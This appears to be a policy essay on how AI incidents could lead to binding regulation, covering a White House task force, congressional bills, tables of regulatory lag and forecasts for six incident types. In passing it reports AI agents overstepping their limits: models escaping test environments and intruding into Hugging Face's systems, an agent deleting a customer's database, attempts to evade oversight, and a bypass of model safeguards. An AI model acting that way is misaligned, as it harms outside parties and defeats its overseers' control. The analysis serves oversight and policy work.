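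The task force moved towards leniency on 12 November, when its officials suggested that federal agencies limit companies' liability over cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. The source is an unnamed official quoted in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also covered the task force's liability recommendations, according to Newsroom America. Officials argued that agencies' usual thresholds for taking action may be out of date and may discourage companies from sharing information.

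The argument has some merit, because a company that expects punishment for every incident it admits has a reason not to look for any. Mozilla made a similar distinction when it treated Comodo, which had reported its false certificates, more leniently than DigiNotar, which had not. But other certificate authorities could see from DigiNotar's fate what might happen to them if they stayed silent. The task force has proposed relief for companies that report incidents but no penalty for those that don't. Limiting liability could also weaken the administration's only threat backed by law, which came within days of the accord, when the FTC signalled that it might take legal action against AI companies over unsafe products.

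On 3 December, the task force met the six signatories and published dates for some of their promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
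| Put its own minimum standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The planned controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is the closest that any federal measure comes to a default for models under test. The first deadlines are useful because the public will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the year. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, each company writes its own minimum standards, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

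Voluntary deadlines like these are easy to miss, as Snowflake showed with its November 2025 date for ending password-only logins.

### Bills in Congress

Members of the House introduced a kill-switch bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its sponsors had probably started work before the disclosure, since few people can draft a bill on a technical subject in two days. In July, a power to shut models down would have come too late, because OpenAI discovered the intrusion only after its agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for days. The power would be more useful against a company that knew about a danger and refused to act.

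Congress was already considering a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, was pressing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. He also wanted to add requirements for containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Adding a clause to an existing bill is usually quicker than writing a new bill, and it can link a general bill to a problem voters have just heard about.

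Merken and Scarcella describe two other proposals. One would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before anyone is hurt. It would cover near misses, which the state laws leave out. The other, in the Senate, would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the commerce secretary demand evidence. Such a duty can cover new risks as they emerge, but companies would not know exactly what it required until officials or courts had applied it.

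OpenAI itself asked Congress for binding rules on 9 September. Its proposals included independent assessments, mandatory monitoring for models that do not behave as intended, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and a requirement that companies give prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. The notice requirement would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, even though nobody was injured. Mandatory monitoring would make it harder for a company to avoid discovering incidents.

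Stanciuc warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI can afford evaluators and monitoring systems that a small competitor might struggle to pay for, and a single national standard could spare it from following different rules in each state. Even so, OpenAI's proposals are more specific than anything in the accord it signed 20 days later, and Congress could test how serious the company is by attaching penalties to those proposals.

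In mid-September, still no federal law generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, four weeks before the companies' target date for their boards to review the voluntary accord.

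## Which AI incidents could force binding changes, and how quickly

Older incidents give some idea of how long a federal law on AI intrusions might take and which other routes are quicker. As before, each lag starts at public disclosure. For platforms, it ends when the new default first reached users, because several companies never gave a completion date. For other routes, it ends when the rule began to apply.

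| Route | Cases, from quickest to slowest | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform changes its own default (17 cases) | Gmail, hours; Replit, days; X, 2 weeks; Facebook's app data, 18 days; Zoom, 5 weeks; npm, 52 days; Facebook Live, 2 months; Ring, 7 to 12 weeks; Snowflake, 4 months; Google's data centres, 5 months; OpenAI's age prediction, 5 months; Yahoo Mail, 7 months; Character.AI, 13 months; iOS 8, 15 months; GitHub, 16 months; WhatsApp, 17 months; Facebook's HTTPS, 25 months | Hours to 25 months | 4 months |
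| Gatekeeper sets a condition (7 cases) | Firefox and DigiNotar, 2 days; Chrome and eMudhra, 3 days; card networks and Pornhub, 6 days; logging of Symantec's certificates, 8 months; Mastercard's adult-content rule, 10 months; Chrome's removal of Symantec, 21 months; logging of all certificates, 80 months | 2 days to 80 months | 8 months |
| Government uses existing powers (6 cases) | FCC ruling on AI voices, 18 days; UK offence on intimate images, 5 weeks; Zoom's New York agreement, 2 months; US order after SolarWinds, 5 months; Facebook's FTC order, 25 months; Ring's consent order, over 3 years | 18 days to over 3 years | 3.5 months |
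| Legislature passes a new statute (9 cases) | Australia's violent-video law, 22 days; free credit freezes, 12 months; SB 243, 14 months; Take It Down Act, 31 months; California's password law, 38 months; EU one-hour rule, 39 months; UK Online Safety Act, 78 months; UK password rules, 90 months; EU Cyber Resilience Act, 134 months | 22 days to 134 months | 38 months |

Thirty-nine lags are too few for precise medians, and some share a cause, such as the four platform cases that stem from the Snowden disclosures. Most of the incidents are famous and all led to a change, so the table can't show how likely a change is. Adding Meta's disabled support tool, OpenAI's new test controls and Instagram's announcement about self-harm images would cut the platform median from four months to about two. Adding the American rule on two-factor authentication in hospitals, still unfinished nearly three years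 after the attack on Change Healthcare, would raise the figures for existing powers.

The gatekeeper median is misleading because the cases fall into two groups. Gatekeepers took less than a week when they cut off one firm, and at least eight months when they changed the rules for many firms or acted against a very large one. Among the statutes, California's password law was adopted after 23 months and applied 15 months later, which makes it the median on both measures.

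### The dispute over AI warning shots

People who work on AI policy use "warning shot" for an event that does limited harm, or none, but makes a much larger danger believable. Some expect a warning shot to make regulation possible, because they think the risks of advanced AI will seem too abstract to justify expensive rules until voters and politicians have seen something go wrong. Their best precedent is Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe, and within five months governments had agreed two binding conventions, one on giving warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping with them.

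Sceptics answer that Chernobyl was unusually likely to lead to treaties. The fallout had one obvious source, and an international agency already had the staff to draft them. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding international plan.

They also doubt that people will agree on what an AI disaster means. Suppose an AI system that balances a region's electricity supply causes a day-long blackout. One power company blames a storm, another blames a faulty update, and rumours spread that foreign hackers were responsible. By the time investigators identify the AI system as the cause, many people have settled on another explanation. After a near miss, everyone may agree on the cause but treat it as a bug that the company has fixed. After several such bugs, people may stop paying attention. Even a legislature frightened enough to act may adopt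 the wrong remedy.

Past incidents support some of these objections more than others. Confusion over cause has slowed courts more than companies or legislators. OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, but it introduced age prediction within five months of his parents' lawsuit, and California passed SB 243 without waiting for a verdict. The public learned the cause of the Hugging Face incident within five days because OpenAI identified its own models, but a criminal who used an AI agent would have no reason to come forward.

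Habituation has not set in yet, though less than five months is too short a time to rule it out. The federal response became stronger as incidents accumulated, from silence in July to the "not optional" statement in October and dated promises in December. Members of Congress also cite the intrusions. On 19 November three House members outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for frontier models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". But this attention has not yet produced a law. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee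 this Summer*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone.

The worry about wrong remedies has the most support. Google's HTTPS switch would not have stopped the Aurora attackers, and most of Facebook's changes in April 2018 had little to do with Cambridge Analytica. AI already has an example. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred it from letting any foreign national use them. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5's users from reaching Mythos's hacking abilities. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States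 and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for everyone.

A ban based on nationality did not fit the problem, because a trick for bypassing safeguards works just as well for an American. Anthropic also said that the trick was narrow and would work on rival models that the government had not restricted. The department probably relied on a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and officials published neither the order nor their reasons. They lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order came as quickly as anything in the table, but it lasted 18 days and set no rule for later models.

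It also shows that an incident does not need a victim to have an effect. The announcement of an earlier Mythos model in April had no victim either, yet *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) credits it with a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate. Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks began to take them seriously.

A demonstration alone can force a change when experts can check it and nobody has to give anything up. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a file. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. At half strength, a key that should take 2^128 steps to break takes only 2^64, about 18 billion billion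 times fewer. According to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), an AI model working with one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported. They could act quickly because nobody had deployed it. Firesheep was just as convincing, but Facebook took 25 months to act on it because outside developers and slow phones depended on the old setting. Encryption is closer to Facebook's case when it is already in use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Organisations will need more than a day to make that change because they will have to replace software in millions of devices.

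### Forecasts for six kinds of incident

The five conditions are a visible victim, one missing control that people can name, a ready fix with tolerable drawbacks, one actor who can switch the fix on, and an existing legal power or draft rule. The forecasts below apply these conditions to six kinds of AI incident. Every lag is inferred from the older cases and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

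| Incident | Conditions met | Likely change and who would impose it | Inferred lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a child | All five, though age checks are an imperfect fix | AI company restricts minors' accounts | 1 to 6 months |
| | | A US state makes restrictions binding | 12 to 24 months |
| Agent breaks into outside systems | Draft rules exist; the other four only partly | Developer isolates its tests | Days to weeks |
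| | | California widens its reporting duty | 14 to 18 months |
| | | Congress sets safety standards | 30 months or more |
| AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Visible victim, nameable control and legal power; no single actor | Sector regulator issues an emergency order to operators | 3 weeks to 6 months |
| | | The same regulator writes permanent rules | 2 to 4 years |
| Help with a biological weapon | Visible victim if the attack succeeds; legal power; part of a fix | Commerce Department restricts the model | Days to weeks |
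| | | Congress makes DNA suppliers screen orders | 6 to 24 months |
| Theft of model weights | One actor and a legal power; no visible victim | Commerce Department or military buyers set security requirements | 1 to 6 months |
| Slow, diffuse harm | One actor; little else | Courts and attorneys general, through verdicts and settlements | 5 years or more |

**Harm to a child** has the best chance of producing a binding rule. Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at Oxford, told a conference in Dublin that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and predicted that more incidents would bring more regulation (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). Companies can also easily take a first step by switching off a feature for every account they believe is a minor's. A new case could lead to an amendment in about 12 months, the time SB 243 took, because California's legislators pass most bills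 once a year, however urgent they are. The rule will probably be narrower than campaigners want, as it was when Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

**An agent that breaks into outside systems** is the only kind of incident on the list that has clearly happened several times. The victims have mostly been technology companies, whose troubles affect few voters directly. If an attack forced a hospital to cancel operations, more voters would feel the harm, and the federal forecast would change. The state forecast is firmer because California's timetable is known. If legislators take up the changes that Newsom asked his agencies to recommend, a law signed in autumn 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028, about 17 months after OpenAI's disclosure. Other states might copy it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, along with California and New York, among the states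 whose frontier AI laws include incident reporting.

A wider reporting duty would still need a design that lets regulators punish developers without deterring reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine dangerous industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that regulators rarely use one system both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because fines deter reports. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight separate voluntary reporting programmes, for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and others. California could likewise separate learning from punishment by fining developers that hide serious incidents and collecting reports of near misses through a confidential channel that carries no fines.

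After **an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure**, regulators would probably impose new duties on the operators who were attacked before imposing any on AI companies. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. Within three weeks, the agency responsible for pipeline security ordered operators to report cyber incidents. It could act quickly because it already had the authority and knew which companies to contact.

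Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of those incidents are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

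Many of the attackers used cheap models that anyone can download, or illegally resold access. No company can recall a downloaded model, so a rule for developers would not stop those attackers. The British agency added that the attacks were faster and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A regulator who reads that will tell hospitals and water companies to install updates and require two-factor authentication. This is sensible but rather unfair, because a small clinic then pays to protect itself from a danger it did nothing to create. The American hospital rule has already stalled over such costs.

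**Help with a biological weapon** could lead to the quickest government order. Just Security explains that the 2018 export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for any activity it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, which suits this case better than it suited a jailbreak. Many companies that make DNA to order already have part of a fix in place, checking each order against known dangerous sequences, but no federal law requires them to. An attack that killed people would probably lead to such a law within a year or two.

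A foiled plot might not lead to any changes. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. The criteria ruled out an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, even though they included a test meant to catch near misses.

**Theft of model weights** causes no visible injuries, at least at first. The thief can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot see what happens next. Gomez and colleagues would have companies report a theft immediately, just as countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. California's law requires a report only after an injury or death. The forecast of one to six months assumes that officials suspect a foreign government. If they suspect an ordinary criminal, the company might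 tighten its own security and the public might hear very little.

**Slow, diffuse harm** is the least likely to produce a rule, because the public never learns of it all at once. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Most of their conversations would look too minor to report individually, and nobody knows how many of these people would have been ill anyway. Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses, but companies would first have to agree on what to count. Without such monitoring, a response could take years. For social media, four and a half years passed between the leak of Facebook's internal research in September 2021 and the jury verdicts against Meta in March 2026.

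### Where the comparison with older cases weakens

Incidents on older platforms had a ready fix, such as requiring a second login factor, more often than AI incidents will. Developers have no comparable setting that makes a model pursue the goals they intended. They can limit what a model can access and monitor what it does, but OpenAI's models escaped limits of this kind. When legislators can't name a setting to require, they tend to require procedures, such as audits and written plans, which a company can follow and still have an unsafe model.

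Causes are also harder to prove with AI. Investigators could read Mirai's code and see its list of passwords. A harmful conversation with a chatbot is private, the same question can produce a different answer the next day, and the company holds most of the records. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute told the Dublin conference that it took whistleblowers and internal studies to produce enough evidence to act on social media, and that chatbots would be harder still. One way around the problem is to change what a victim has to prove. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, so Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI had meant to attack it.

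Models also change faster than statutes. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three serious federal bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, so it would cover unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations.

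The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could order a dangerous model halted almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in July 2027, a year after OpenAI's disclosure, they would begin in January 2029, 30 months after the disclosure. That is quicker than the median statute in the table but very slow for AI. If Congress had passed such a law in July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, most of it would not have applied during any of the 2026 intrusions.

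Some delay is hard to avoid because the government would need to hire evaluators and write standards. The bill partly makes up for this by letting officials set requirements and revise them as the technology changes. For example, they could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or require a set amount of human oversight. This power would stay useful longer than a fixed rule about passwords, but its effect would depend more on who holds office. The bill would also let states pass stronger laws, unlike the credit-freeze law that Congress passed after the Equifax breach.

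### Who could act as a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper could act long before 2029. Cloud providers look like the obvious candidates, because AI companies rent much of the enormous computing power they need. A provider could require customers to use isolated test environments and cut off any that didn't. It could cut off a small firm within days, as Google did to eMudhra.

A cloud provider probably would not cut off a leading AI developer. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google trains its own models. A provider that cut off one of these companies would damage its own investment or be accused of hurting a rival. Google had a similar conflict of interest when it decided whether Chrome should trust Symantec's certificates, but it earned nothing from those certificates. Browser makers also had more leverage than cloud providers do, because people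 used their browsers to reach every website, whereas an AI company can move its work to another provider or build its own data centres.

Apple and Google control the app stores on nearly all phones and could remove a chatbot's app within hours. In January 2026 three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok until X dealt with the sexualised images, but both apps stayed in the stores. Removal would have hurt X, but people could still have used Grok through a browser. App stores are better placed to protect children, because they often know from a family's account that a phone belongs to a child. A 2025 Utah law requires them to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. If the store checked ages, each chatbot company would not have to guess them, though a child could still borrow a parent's phone.

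Insurers can press a company to be more careful by charging it more, refusing to cover it, inspecting it, or making safety measures a condition of the policy. But insurance also creates moral hazard, since a company may take less care once somebody else will pay for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect. Trout expects regulation by insurance to work best for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers already punish a company for selling them a faulty product, but they have little reason to leave one whose model damages a stranger's computers.

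Trout works for a firm that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but he does not claim that the market will manage it alone. Insurers have sometimes underpriced coverage to win customers, or accepted a completed checklist in place of real precautions. He recommends a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to care how safely the others worked. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would then be checking its own precautions. Insurers could therefore begin to act as gatekeepers for catastrophic risks only after a legislature had passed such a law, which would take time.
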